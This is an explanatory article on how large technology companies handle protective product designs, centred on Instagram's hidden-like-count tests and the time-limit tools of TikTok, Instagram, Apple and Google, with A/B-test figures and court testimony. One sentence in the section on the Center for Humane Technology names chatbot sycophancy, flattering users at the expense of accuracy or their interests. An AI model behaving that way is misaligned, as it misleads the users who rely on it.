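# Whether ethical product designs survive at large technology companies

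## What ethical design patterns are and how companies decide their fate

An ethical design pattern is a reusable product feature or default that a company chooses to protect its users' interests, even if it may reduce usage or revenue. Examples include hidden like counts, daily time limits, private accounts for teenagers and chatbots that do not flatter. Designers and campaigners have argued for such features for more than a decade, and large technology companies, including Meta, Google, Apple and OpenAI, have adopted many of them. Some disappeared within a few years, and others remain but do very little. These outcomes depend a lot on how the companies earn money and decide which changes to launch.

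Researchers have no settled name for ethical design patterns. The closest is "bright patterns", which *Promoting Bright Patterns* (2023) defines as persuasive interface features that put users' well-being and goals ahead of their momentary desires and the aims of the business. Its examples include a prompt that makes people confirm a possibly toxic comment before they post it, and limits on time in an app. The definition is a little narrow because it leaves out protections that don't persuade, such as a private account that limits who can see a teenager's photos. It also requires someone at the company to make the hard judgment of what users really want, as opposed to what they keep tapping on.

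A dark pattern is an interface that benefits a company by steering users into choices they would not otherwise make. The designer Harry Brignull first drew wide attention to the practice with examples from shopping and travel sites (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2024, *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*). The European Union's Digital Services Act now forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users.

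Two teams might design the same app's notification screen differently for someone using it at half past ten at night. The first team shows a large blue button, "Keep me in the loop", that turns on notifications at all hours. Below it, in small grey type, is the alternative, "No thanks, I don't care what my friends are doing", a trick Brignull calls confirmshaming. The second team shows a single line, "Notifications are silent until 7 a.m.", beside an ordinary switch. Both screens let the user choose either setting with one tap, but they lead to different results for a tired user who taps the most obvious option or does nothing.

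Many designs fall between these two screens. A video that starts automatically after the last one deceives nobody, but it raises engagement, meaning measured use of a product (time spent, sessions, clicks, posts or daily return). Chen and colleagues posed as a teenager in the EU and went through all 17 services that the European Commission then classed as very large online platforms. They found 583 instances of 63 kinds of design that prolong engagement, with social media services using twice as many as the others. Many ethical design patterns remove or weaken one of those 63 kinds.

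### Where the idea came from

The academic work on ethical design patterns grew out of value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers who follow it identify the people a system will affect and the values at stake, such as privacy or autonomy, and consider both throughout design and testing.

The idea reached a wider public through Tristan Harris, a designer at Google who circulated a slide presentation there in 2013. Marsden's *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing* reproduces the transcript. Harris argued that products exploit known human weaknesses. People misjudge how long a quick look will take, respond to unpredictable rewards as gamblers do to slot machines, and fear missing something. He called the result an arms race, because successful products compete by exploiting these weaknesses and no company can stop without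 giving up growth. He thought start-ups were too small to end it, so change had to come from the large firms that set the defaults for everybody else. He considered Google well placed to do this because its business was to answer people's questions and let them get on with their lives. This last claim is weak, since an earlier slide had used a night lost to YouTube, which Google owned, as an example of the problem.

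Harris later left Google, feeling limited in what he could change there, according to Voices of VR's *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*. He started a campaign called Time Well Spent and then a nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology. Voices of VR credits the campaign with getting features for more mindful use into the iPhone and Android. Marsden also traces Android's 2018 digital wellbeing dashboard to the 2013 slides, but concedes that a reader might dismiss Google's new vision as a public relations move.

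The Center has since moved away from Harris's early hope that a large company would lead. In *How Does Design Impact Our Experience of Technology?*, written for the Center, Furlong says that technology companies lack clear incentives to think about safety when they design, and usually add safeguards only after a crisis. He wants design codes for social media and stricter liability for AI developers. The design choices he identifies include sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

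### How time turns into money

An advertising business's revenue is roughly the number of ads it shows multiplied by the average price of an ad. Engagement increases both. More time in a feed makes room for more ads, and the company learns more about a person's tastes from each tap, which helps it pick ads that the person will respond to and that advertisers will pay more for.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion revenue from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026). The company showed 10% more ads than a year earlier at a 14% higher average price. Together, these increases raised ad revenue by about 25%, which is nearly all of the 26% growth. In its quarterly report to 31 March 2026, Meta lists "decreases in user engagement, including time spent on our products"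 first among the things that could reduce that revenue.

Companies earn more from some users' time than from others', though. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in February 2026 that the app makes less money from teenagers than from any other age group. Fortune (2026) reports that he attributed this to teenagers seldom clicking on ads. If he is right, a feature that reduces the time teenagers spend on the app should cost the company comparatively little, at least in the short run.

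### From proposal to launch

A change to a large app usually starts as a short written proposal covering what to change, for which users, and which metric it should affect. Engineers build it and the company runs an A/B test, an experiment that gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Instagram tested hidden like counts this way. Because users are chosen at random, a difference too big to be explained by chance must come from the change. The team presents its results at a launch review, where managers and analysts from elsewhere in the company can object, and an executive decides any disagreements the review can't resolve.

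*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify handles the results. The team chooses at least one success metric that it hopes to raise. It also chooses guardrail metrics, such as revenue or listening time, that a change must not lower by more than a set amount. Spotify recommends launching a change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail holds. The company also checks the experiment itself, for example whether the two groups are the sizes that random assignment should produce.

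In an invented example, a video app tests a pause screen that appears at 11 p.m. People without it spend an average of 50 minutes a day in the app, and people with it spend 49.65 minutes, a fall of 0.7%. The analysts report a 95% confidence interval from −1.2% to −0.2%. The method for calculating such an interval would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments; loosely, the interval is the range of effects that the data leave plausible. Zero lies outside it, so the pause screen very probably does reduce time in the app. If the guardrail allows a fall of at most 1%, the best estimate is within the limit, but the feature fails the test because the interval includes falls of more than 1%. With four times as many users, the interval would be half as wide, about −0.95% to −0.45%, and the same feature with the same effect would pass.

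The screen would still be in trouble at Spotify, which also checks its success and guardrail metrics for any statistically significant fall, however small, and the bigger test has found one. A screen meant to get people off the app at night reduces time spent if it works, so it will fail wherever time spent is a protected metric. The team could choose a success metric that captures the benefit, such as the share of users who say they went to bed when they meant to. But as Schultzberg and colleagues explain, a company can let the team choose success metrics while making checks on important company metrics compulsory, which leaves the team no say over which declines count against the feature.

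Companies do make exceptions to guardrails, but mostly not for protective features like the pause screen. *AgentX* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a system in which AI agents propose changes to the recommendation feed, write the code, run the A/B tests and pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. A change that does moderate damage to a guardrail can go ahead by exception if its gain is large enough. A pause screen would bring no such gain. Its loss would also be large by Kuaishou's standards, since one of the system's headline results is a 0.561% increase in time spent in the app, and the imaginary pause screen reduces that time by 0.7%. But the agents' 374 ideas produced only 10 changes fit to launch. Most proposals of every kind fail, so one abandoned safety feature is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

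This process produces advice, which Spotify calls a "shipping recommendation". Executives can approve a design despite bad results or reject one despite good results. At some companies, very few people can overrule the executives. Meta tells its investors that Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls a majority of shareholder votes.

### Why defaults matter more than settings

A default is the setting a user has without choosing anything. An opt-in feature stays off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out feature stays on until the user turns it off. Both give the user the same options, but how much the feature is used can differ enormously.

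Instagram's Take a Break, which prompts people to pause after a set time in the app, was originally opt-in. *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*, an article in The Next Web, reports August 2026 testimony from Volichenko, a former member of Instagram's mental wellbeing team, that roughly two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted the app's features for limiting excessive use. Instagram had considered turning the tool on by default but refused because it considered the trade-off to core metrics undesirable. The time teenagers spent in the app therefore mattered to Instagram, regardless of how much ad revenue they brought in. Instagram did not turn the feature on by default for teenagers until late 2024.

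The hypothetical pause screen shows why opt-in is a tempting compromise. Suppose the company offers the screen as a setting and 2% of users turn it on. If it affects them as it affected the people in the test, total time falls by 0.014% instead of 0.7%, which is too small to trigger any guardrail. The benefit shrinks by the same factor, but the company can still truthfully announce the feature.

Low uptake may also mean that people do not want a tool. Mosseri told the court, "Most teens didn't want it," and that is probably part of the reason. eNCA (2026) reports internal figures showing adoption of 1.8% for Take a Break and 8.7% for Quiet Mode, which silences notifications at night, so teenagers evidently liked Quiet Mode better. But Instagram's director of product design, Francesco Fogu, conceded that the company knew adoption would be lower for tools that were not on by default.

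### Four outcomes

A proposal such as the pause screen can end in four ways. "Dropped" means that the company removed the feature or never launched it. "Weakened" means that it launched a milder form, such as a small reminder instead of a full-screen pause. "Kept in name" means that the feature is present but has little effect, like a pause screen deep in a settings menu that hardly anyone opens. "Kept" means that the feature is present and works as intended, so people see the pause screen and some of them put the phone down.

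Telling the last two apart requires data on use or effect, which companies seldom publish. A legal requirement does not determine a feature's category either. European law required websites to ask before tracking visitors, but *Promoting Bright Patterns* points out that companies filled the resulting cookie banners with dark patterns. Features also move between categories, since changing a default can bring a neglected setting to most users.

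### What the evidence can show

Much of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from internal research, presentations and messages that leaks or lawsuits have made public. Employees wrote these documents for colleagues, and they sometimes include reasons for a refusal that a press release would leave out. But leakers and plaintiffs choose which documents come out. Fortune (2026) reports that when lawyers for the states suing Meta pressed Mosseri on Take a Break in August 2026, he objected that they had picked one feature out of many. His objection has some merit, but a reader of court records can't easily check how much. Testimony needs the same care. According to Fortune (2026), Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company consistently put profits ahead of safety. He was an informed insider, but the states called him because he held that view.

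Companies also choose which figures to publicize. When Take a Break launched in December 2021, Mosseri wrote that in early tests more than 90% of the teenagers who turned it on had kept it on. He later acknowledged in court that the share of teenagers using it was in the low single digits before it became a default (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Both figures can be true, but only the second indicates how many teenagers the feature reached.

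Even the internal figures differ. The states showed the jury a document that put the level at 1.8% "at one point" (Michigan Public, 2026), about nine times Volichenko's two in 1,000. The two figures may count different users or come from different months. A longer trial might have cleared this up, but Meta settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial opened. Meta (2026) presented the settlement as "building on our longstanding efforts", while the California Attorney General repeated the allegation that Meta had misled families about the risks.

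Even full disclosure would not remove another bias. Failures reach court more often than successes, because people don't sue over a default that works or leak the memo that approved it. The documented cases therefore probably make failure look more common than it is, though nobody can say by how much. They are better evidence of how a particular decision was made, especially where the A/B test itself is public. A randomised comparison can be interpreted the same way whoever releases it, although someone still chose which test to release.

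## Hiding like counts on Instagram

Instagram's attempt to hide like counts is unusually well documented, and the public record includes the results of the A/B tests. In April 2019 the company announced that it would test a feed in which only the person who posted a photo could see its like count. Mosseri wanted to "depressurize Instagram", above all for young people, according to Platformer's *What Instagram really learned from hiding like counts*. Trials started in Canada in May. By July they were expanding to six more countries, according to *Instagram Is Testing a Change That Could Benefit Your Mental Health* (Ortutay, 2019). Meta, then called Facebook, later tested the idea on its main app in Australia.

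Inside the company, the effort to hide like counts was called Project Daisy. Most of the public data from its tests comes from *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a Harvard Kennedy School discussion paper. The paper draws on the documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave to Congress and the press in 2021.

### What the prototype hid

Suppose a 15-year-old posts a photo that gets 11 likes, and a classmate posts one that gets 240. Under Daisy, each girl sees only her own total. The first girl can still be disappointed by her 11 likes, but her classmates can't see the number, and she can't compare it with 240. One participant in Instagram's research liked that other people couldn't see the count: "Everybody else will just see that I posted, which is pretty lit."

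Instagram tried at least two versions of hidden like counts, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta (2023). "Pure Daisy" hid the counts on everyone else's posts, while "Popular Daisy" left them visible on posts from certain accounts with many followers. Pure Daisy did more to reduce unfavourable comparison.

### What the test cost

Instagram ran its main test from 14 November to 25 December 2019 on 12% of its monthly users. It was a network test, which usually means giving a change to clusters of connected people instead of scattered individuals. Testing scattered individuals would not have worked here, because a girl doesn't get the benefit of hidden like counts if her classmates can all still see hers.

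The table shows how people with Daisy differed from people without it, along with the margins of error from the leaked documents. Where the margin is larger than the difference, the test did not establish whether the measure had changed.

| Measure | Instagram | Facebook (Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | −0.23% ± 2.29 |
| Ads seen in the feed | −0.060% ± 0.189 | −0.29% ± 0.27 |
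| Ad clicks | −0.923% ± 0.295 | −0.43% ± 0.31 |
| Clicks per ad seen in the feed | −0.612% ± 0.317 | −0.20% ± 0.27 |
| Sessions | −0.281% ± 0.213 | −0.45% ± 0.28 |
| Time spent | −0.290% ± 0.235 | −0.21% ± 0.24 |

Instagram lost between 0.1% and 1.9% of its revenue from these users, probably because they clicked on fewer ads, though they saw about as many in the feed as before. It isn't obvious why hiding like counts would reduce ad clicks. Perhaps people who stop less often for posts also stop less often for ads. One participant said they would scroll past a meme unless it had something like a hundred thousand likes, in which case they might stop and read it.

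Facebook did not publish Instagram's revenue separately at the time, so converting the estimated 1% loss into dollars requires assuming a revenue figure. If Instagram was earning $20 billion a year, a round number chosen for illustration, the best estimate of the loss is $200 million a year, with an interval from $20 million to $380 million.

Even that wide range understates the uncertainty. The test covered six weeks before Christmas, which may not represent the year. Advertisers with fixed budgets may also have shifted spending from users in the test to other users, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the loss from a full launch. Daisy would still have failed the 1% guardrail from the earlier pause-screen example, because the interval includes losses of nearly 2%.

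The Facebook revenue figure is too imprecise to show whether Daisy reduced revenue. It is compatible with anything from a 2.5% loss to a 2% gain, so the lack of a statistically significant change is not evidence that revenue was unaffected. The small falls in ads seen, ad clicks and sessions are better evidence of Daisy's effect. Company staff called the results for the two apps "directionally aligned", which seems fair.

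Teenagers on Instagram left 2.7% fewer comments and gave 1.0% fewer likes, but their time in the app showed no clear change (−0.185% ± 0.485).

The number of people posting to the feed on a given day barely changed under Daisy, either among teenagers (−0.035% ± 0.592) or overall (−0.016% ± 0.423). An increase might have allowed Daisy to pay for itself, and there was some reason to hope for one, because in earlier research 37% of teenagers had named too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post.

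### What it did for users

Instagram also surveyed people in the test after three weeks and after seven. About 5,500 younger users answered the second survey. Those with Daisy cared slightly less about how many likes they got (an average answer of 2.80, against 2.92 without it) and compared their likes with other people's less often (2.44 against 2.64). Both effects had an r of 0.07, on a scale from 0 (the feature makes no difference to people's answers) to 1 (it accounts for them completely). By convention, 0.1 counts as small.

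The drawback was about as large as the benefit. Younger users with Daisy found it harder to see which posts were popular (3.34 against 3.51), again with an r of 0.07. Karen North, a social media expert at the University of Southern California, had told Fortune (2019) that users look to likes to understand what is popular, and that hiding them would address individuals' problems at the expense of "the coming together of groups".

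When Instagram asked how good people had felt while looking at their feed, younger users averaged 3.51 with Daisy and 3.52 without it.

These numbers help reconcile two accounts of Daisy that seem contradictory. Massachusetts's complaint quotes internal research that found Daisy had "a statistically significant impact" on social comparison. But in 2020 employees showed Zuckerberg a slide that read, "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures" (quoted in Screenagers from the Wall Street Journal). The accounts can both be true because Daisy slightly reduced a particular kind of unpleasant comparison without making people feel detectably better in general. A later internal survey of about 100,000 people, conducted in March and April 2020, found a 2% reduction in negative social comparison. The complaint's account of Daisy doesn't mention the size of the effect.

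Two percent is a small effect for any one person, and Daisy's supporters inside the company emphasized how many people it would help. One wrote that it was a rare product change that "can improve well-being for almost everyone that uses our products". That argument is reasonable for an app with a billion users if most of them have the feature on.

### Experiments outside the company

Independent researchers could not switch off real like counts, so some asked people to imagine hidden ones. Wallace and Buil (2020), in *Hiding Instagram Likes*, asked American adults how many likes would satisfy them. The participants then imagined that their post about climate change had received a lot more or a lot fewer than that, and that their followers either could or could not see the number. People whose followers could not see it reported less negative feeling (2.69 against 2.99 on a five-point scale).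 But hiding the count made a difference only when the post had received more likes than they wanted, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the feature spares people embarrassment. Hiding the count had no clear effect on loneliness.

The experiment is weak evidence, however. Wallace and Buil began with 436 participants and kept the 280 who could correctly say which scenario they had read. Only 56% of those with hidden counts correctly said whether the counts were hidden or visible, compared with 96% of those with visible counts. Excluding people after random assignment can leave groups that differed before the experiment began. Participants also felt worse about a successful post than about a failed one, which is strange.

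People's predictions of their own behaviour may be unreliable. When X, formerly Twitter, hid the names of people who had liked a post, users in a survey rated themselves more likely to like controversial posts. Yet *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) found no detectable increase in likes on such posts.

Studies of real behaviour also have problems if they lack a control group. Giddings, in *Australian Like counts drop 15% following Instagram Like hiding test*, reported that 55,809 Australian influencers received 15% fewer likes on average after the trial reached their country. In Instagram's randomised test, likes fell by 1.2% across all users. Influencers may depend more on visible popularity than other people, but a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of everything else that changed in those months.

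Like counts are only part of what makes people compare themselves with others. In *The effect of Instagram “likes” on women’s social comparison and body dissatisfaction*, Tiggemann, Hayden and colleagues showed 220 female students pictures of thin or average-sized women, with high or low like counts. The pictures of thin women left students more dissatisfied with their bodies and faces than the pictures of average-sized women did. Daisy, Instagram's project to hide like counts, would have left the pictures of thin women in the feed.

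On the other hand, hiding popularity may have a benefit that Instagram's surveys didn't measure. *Exposure to Social Engagement Metrics Increases Vulnerability to Misinformation* (2020) describes a game in which players judged news articles shown with random totals of likes and shares. Seeing the totals made players more vulnerable to misinformation, so the signal that Instagram's users missed doesn't always serve them well.

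### From a launch date to a setting

The company's research team tentatively recommended launching Daisy on Instagram. They conceded that their findings did not strongly support a launch, which made the case for it "a judgment call", but they cited "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics". They advised against launching it on Facebook, where likes were "not a top concern for people". This was true of older users, but teenagers, who made up only about 5% of Facebook's users, had responded much as they did on Instagram.

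The plan was to launch Daisy, the project to hide like counts, on Instagram from 3 March 2020 and to "ensure credit ladders up to the Facebook company". According to a profile of Mosseri from early that year, archived by News Sniffer, Daisy was also expected within months. Staff were still testing variations, such as showing "thousands of likes" instead of an exact number.

Daisy did not launch in March. In a later document, staff weighed whether to launch it with more research and some adjustments, or block it because it had missed commercial targets, including revenue. The pandemic may explain a few weeks of the 14-month delay, but it hardly explains the rest.

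According to Massachusetts, researchers recommended Daisy again in October 2020. That same month, Facebook (2020) published comments by one of its researchers, Cheng, who suggested that people around the world might compare themselves with others less if like counts were less prominent. But someone at the company had already called Daisy "extremely low on the long list of problems we need to solve", and Meta stopped funding the team before the end of the year.

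This was awkward, because Mosseri had been promoting the idea in public. Employees complained that he had "all but promised we'd do this". The company compromised by making hidden counts optional. Instagram began testing the setting in April 2021, as Fortune (2021) reported, and on 26 May Instagram (2021) announced that everyone could now hide the counts on other people's posts, on their own posts, or on both. Facebook's users got the option too, although staff had recommended dropping Daisy there. The company gave up little by offering the option. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Instagram will let users hide likes. Follower counts are staying*, tests had shown little effect on how much people used the product.

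An individual setting also protects people less than a default would, even those who turn it on. If a girl whose post got 11 likes is the only one in her class who hides her count, her classmates may guess why. They couldn't infer anything from her missing count if everyone's were hidden.

### Mixed feedback or lost revenue

Instagram said it made hidden like counts opt-in because hiding them was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others", particularly people who used the counts to see what was popular. Mosseri added in a briefing that the change had affected people's feelings, and their use of the app, less than the company had expected. Massachusetts says it is false that Daisy was less effective than Meta had hoped. The published survey results fit Mosseri's account better, at least on feelings.

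The best evidence of mixed feedback comes from figures that Massachusetts uses against Meta. In an internal document from August 2021, staff reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when the feature was opt-in, while 35% left them hidden when it was opt-out. Changing the default increased use almost fiftyfold, but about 65% of people still turned the counts back on. That is a large share of people to change a default setting, and Instagram may have displayed the choice prominently. Even so, most people seem to have wanted the counts. The teenagers in *Adolescents' perceptions of using likes, comments, and other reactions* could see why someone else might hide like counts, but none planned to do it, and one 14-year-old said, "it's useless for me".

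Divided opinion is a good reason to give people a choice, but it doesn't settle which option should be the default. Hiding likes by default and letting users opt out would have offered the same choice and reached about a third of users instead of fewer than one in a hundred. Before the launch, Meta's researchers wrote that an opt-in setting "is highly unlikely to be useful". Grosser's *Why Instagram's Like Hiding Saga is a PR Stunt* publicly made the same objection and added that people who hid likes would still see comment, view and follower counts.

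Revenue, by contrast, gives a clear reason to prefer opt-in. If the loss is proportional to the number of people using Daisy, the opt-out version would cost 0.35% of revenue, or $70 million a year on the assumed $20 billion, and the opt-in version would cost about $1.4 million. People who choose hidden counts may well differ from the average user, so these figures could be wrong, but they are unlikely to be off by enough to close the gap. Massachusetts alleges that "non-trivial revenue impacts" were among Meta's reasons, along with time spent and long-term retention.

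A former Facebook trust and safety analyst told the Harvard researchers that anything with Daisy's implications for ad revenue would need approval from senior executives, "namely Mark". The analyst worked there in 2018 and 2019, before the decision, and so was describing how the company worked but did not witness the decision itself.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Daisy's weak benefits and users' divided opinions made it easy to give up, and the lost revenue gave the company a reason to do so. If the same survey results had come with a 1% rise in revenue, it's hard to believe the company would have waited 14 months to launch Daisy and then left it off by default.

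Neither explanation works as well for teenagers. Instagram could have hidden counts by default for them alone. Daisy was meant for them, the test found no clear drop in their time on the app, and Mosseri later testified that they bring in less money than any other age group. They did comment less, which might matter to a company worried about keeping its future adult users.

Instagram kept the option to hide like counts, but only 0.72% of people used it. Massachusetts found that like counts were still visible by default in October 2023, including for young users. Hidden counts became the default for minors in New Mexico only through a court order in 2026.

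## Time limits and break reminders

Hiding like counts slightly reduced the time people spent on Instagram as a side effect. A company that launches a time limit is, at least officially, trying to reduce the time people spend on its products, while most of its other teams are trying to increase it. Apple, Google, Instagram and TikTok have all launched time limit tools since 2018, and nearly all of these tools let users continue after a tap or two.

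### What happens when the time runs out

Apple added Screen Time to the iPhone in 2018, and Google began bringing Digital Wellbeing to Android phones the same year. Both show people how long they have spent in each app and let them set daily limits. If someone sets a 30-minute limit for Instagram on an iPhone, a screen covers the app when the time is up, but they can tap "Ignore Limit" to get another minute, another 15 minutes or the rest of the day. On Android, the app's icon is greyed out until midnight once the time is up, but the user can change or delete the timer.

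The tools inside the apps are mostly gentler. Instagram's Take a Break suggests a 10-minute pause once a session passes a set length, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*. TikTok has offered a daily limit since 2019 and made 60 minutes the default for users under 18 in March 2023. A teenager who reaches the limit has to enter a four-digit passcode to continue. The passcode is a weaker barrier than it seems because the teenager normally chooses it. That detail comes from Christakis (2025), in *Expert Report of Dimitri A. Christakis*, which a paediatrician wrote for the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube.

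| Tool | On by default for teenagers? | How the user continues |
|---|---|---|
| Screen Time app limit (Apple) | No | Taps "Ignore Limit" |
| Digital Wellbeing timer (Google) | No | Changes or deletes the timer |
| Take a Break (Instagram, 2021) | No | Dismisses the message |
| Quiet Mode (Instagram, 2023) | No | Keeps scrolling, since it only silences notifications |
| Screen time breaks (TikTok, 2022) | No | Taps "OK", or "Snooze" for 10 more minutes |
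| Daily limit (TikTok, 2023 version) | Yes, at 60 minutes | Enters their own passcode |
| Daily limit (Instagram, 2024 version) | Yes, at 60 minutes | Dismisses the message |

An easy override doesn't prove bad faith. Apple earns most of its money from selling devices and loses little when someone closes Instagram, yet its limits are among the easiest to ignore. An adult may have a good reason to lift a limit she set the day before, and would be annoyed if her phone didn't let her. Limits on both iPhones and Android phones are much harder to override when a parent controls the settings and the child doesn't know the passcode. In that form, Screen Time and Digital Wellbeing count as kept. For people who limit themselves, neither Apple nor Google seems to have published the data on use or effect needed to tell whether the tools are kept or kept only in name.

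### TikTok's test of the 60-minute prompt

Far more is public about TikTok, partly by accident. Kentucky sued the company in October 2024 and redacted the passages of its complaint that drew on internal documents. The redactions were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered the text by copying and pasting it (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*). A judge then sealed the whole complaint, but reporters had already read it.

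According to the complaint, TikTok found in an experiment that the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a fall of 1.4%. A limit that stopped every teenager at 60 minutes would have reduced the average by at least 48.5 minutes. The prompt therefore achieved at most about 3% of that reduction.

TikTok does not seem to have been aiming for much more. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company judged the feature by three measures. The first was whether press coverage made the public trust TikTok more, and none was less screen time. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The company also planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%.

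Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, describe a stricter guardrail, citing a message in which TikTok's head of research and development was willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" for minors and excessive users. The two thresholds may belong to different stages of the project. Either way, TikTok could have tested a stronger feature, since 5% of 108.5 minutes is 5.4 minutes and the prompt reduced use by only 1.5 minutes. A guardrail explains why a company would reject a very effective time limit, but not why this one was so weak. The choice of success measures is a better explanation, because a team that gets credit for media coverage has no reason to keep working on the design once the coverage is good.

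Christakis also cites a TikTok analysis, which estimated that a revamped set of time tools would reduce minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. It is unclear from the documents how this fits with the 1.5 minutes. The analysis may have covered a different version, or only the teenagers who used the tools. Its writer asked whether an effect of that size was "acceptable", and Christakis says he can't tell whether the concern was that it was too small or too big. Ten minutes would be about 9% of the 108.5-minute average, which is over the 5% guardrail and just under the 10% that would have sent the feature back for redesign.

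TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also pointed out that TikTok had introduced default time limits voluntarily. The first objection has some force against the project manager's remark, since a single sentence from a long exchange can mislead, but less against the result of an experiment. In his statement to reporters, Haurek did not dispute the 1.5-minute figure.

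Turning on the daily limit by default greatly increased adoption. Before TikTok rebuilt its time tools, only 0.29% of users had taken them up, although between 20% and 43% had said they would. From January 2024 to January 2025, with the daily limit on by default for minors, monthly adoption ranged from 77% to 91%. Over the same months, about 1.5% of users had turned on screen time breaks, and in most months fewer than 1% had turned on sleep reminders, both of which were opt-in. TikTok had largely solved the adoption problem that contributed to the failure of hidden like counts, but teenagers' use hardly changed. A default can show a prompt to nearly everyone, but most people will dismiss it if that takes only a few seconds.

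TikTok had similar evidence about its break videos, which appear in the feed and suggest that viewers stop watching for a while. An internal study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of them, according to Chapman and Steinberg. One executive called the videos a good talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

The 60-minute prompt fits the description "kept in name" well. It is on by default, but in the only test with a public result, it changed teenagers' use by a minute and a half.

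### How many teenagers used Instagram's tools

Instagram's Take a Break failed at an earlier stage, because hardly anyone turned it on. Before launching it in December 2021, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use it and that an opt-in version would not affect time spent or revenue, according to documents that Chapman and Steinberg cite. Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026) reports that Meta then lowered its adoption target for early 2022 from 0.6% of teenagers to 0.25%, and reached 0.18%.

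The highest figure on record is the 1.8% that the states showed to the jury, which NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) describes as a share of teenagers. Quiet Mode, which also sends automatic replies to messages, was adopted by 8.7%. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* gives both percentages without saying what they are percentages of, but the Quiet Mode figure is probably also a share of teenagers, since the questioning was about them.

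Meta's written answers to the plaintiffs contain different numbers. Christakis lists an adoption rate of 0.1352 for Quiet Mode between July 2023 and April 2024, and 0.0045 for Take a Break between January 2023 and September 2024, without units or a denominator. These rates are almost certainly fractions, because the same table gives 0.0038 for parental supervision, and Christakis elsewhere gives that rate as 0.38% of young users in the United States. If so, 13.5% of the relevant users adopted Quiet Mode and 0.45% adopted Take a Break. Chapman and Steinberg read other entries in the table as percentages, which would make these rates implausibly small.

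Quiet Mode did several times better, whichever pair of figures is right. Teenagers may have preferred it because it asks them to give up notifications rather than the app. But Instagram also promoted it differently. From the day Quiet Mode launched, Instagram by default showed teenagers who used the app late at night a prompt suggesting that they turn it on. A well-timed prompt can get many people to turn on a feature they would never have looked for in a settings menu.

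Volichenko, the former member of Instagram's wellbeing team, said leaders refused to turn Quiet Mode on by default for younger teenagers, as they had with Take a Break. He said the company expected a "notable negative impact" on engagement. That expectation was reasonable, because notifications had started 33% of teenagers' sessions between midnight and 4 a.m., according to an internal presentation. Silencing notifications by default would have removed the trigger for many of those sessions.

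Volichenko also described how fear of such losses spread through the company. If a safety feature caused a large drop in core metrics, several levels of managers would have to report it upwards and explain themselves, according to Stanciuc. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief’s frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Volichenko also testified to being told that his team existed mainly to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits. He left the company unhappy with its values, which might bias his account, but the launch forecasts and adoption figures support it.

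*Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them* (Schenck, 2026) reports Meta's lawyers' argument that even tiny percentages of Instagram's audience amount to hundreds of thousands of teenagers. This is true, and some of those teenagers may have benefited. But the defence is weaker because Meta turned down a version that would have reached far more of them.

Mosseri's explanation, that most teenagers did not want Take a Break, deserves more weight, but those teenagers were not necessarily content with how they used Instagram. In a survey of Instagram users in nine countries, 38% felt they had spent more time on the app than they would have liked. People can want to use an app less and still see no point in a reminder they expect to ignore.

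Instagram kept Take a Break in name only from 2021 to 2024. Quiet Mode is better described as weakened, because it worked as advertised for the minority who used it, but Instagram rejected the stronger version.

### A limit that people could not easily ignore

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song built a stricter tool for the experiment in their 2022 paper *Digital Addiction*. About 2,000 American adults with Android phones installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app on their phone. They could loosen a limit at any time, but the change took effect only the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on their version of the tool, participants could get more time right away, after a wait, or not until the next day.

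Nobody paid the participants to set limits. Over 12 weeks, those who had the tool spent 22 minutes a day less than the others on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a reduction of 16%. That average includes people who had the tool but never used it. Allcott and his colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

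In percentage terms, the effect was more than ten times that of TikTok's prompt. Part of the gap probably comes from the people involved. Adults who sign up for a study of their phone use may be keener to cut down, and better at it, than the average teenager on TikTok. The studies also measured different things, since TikTok tracked time on one app and the experiment tracked total time across several. This does not obviously favour the researchers' tool, because moving from TikTok to Instagram counts as a reduction in TikTok's figures, whereas moving between two apps in the experiment leaves the total unchanged.

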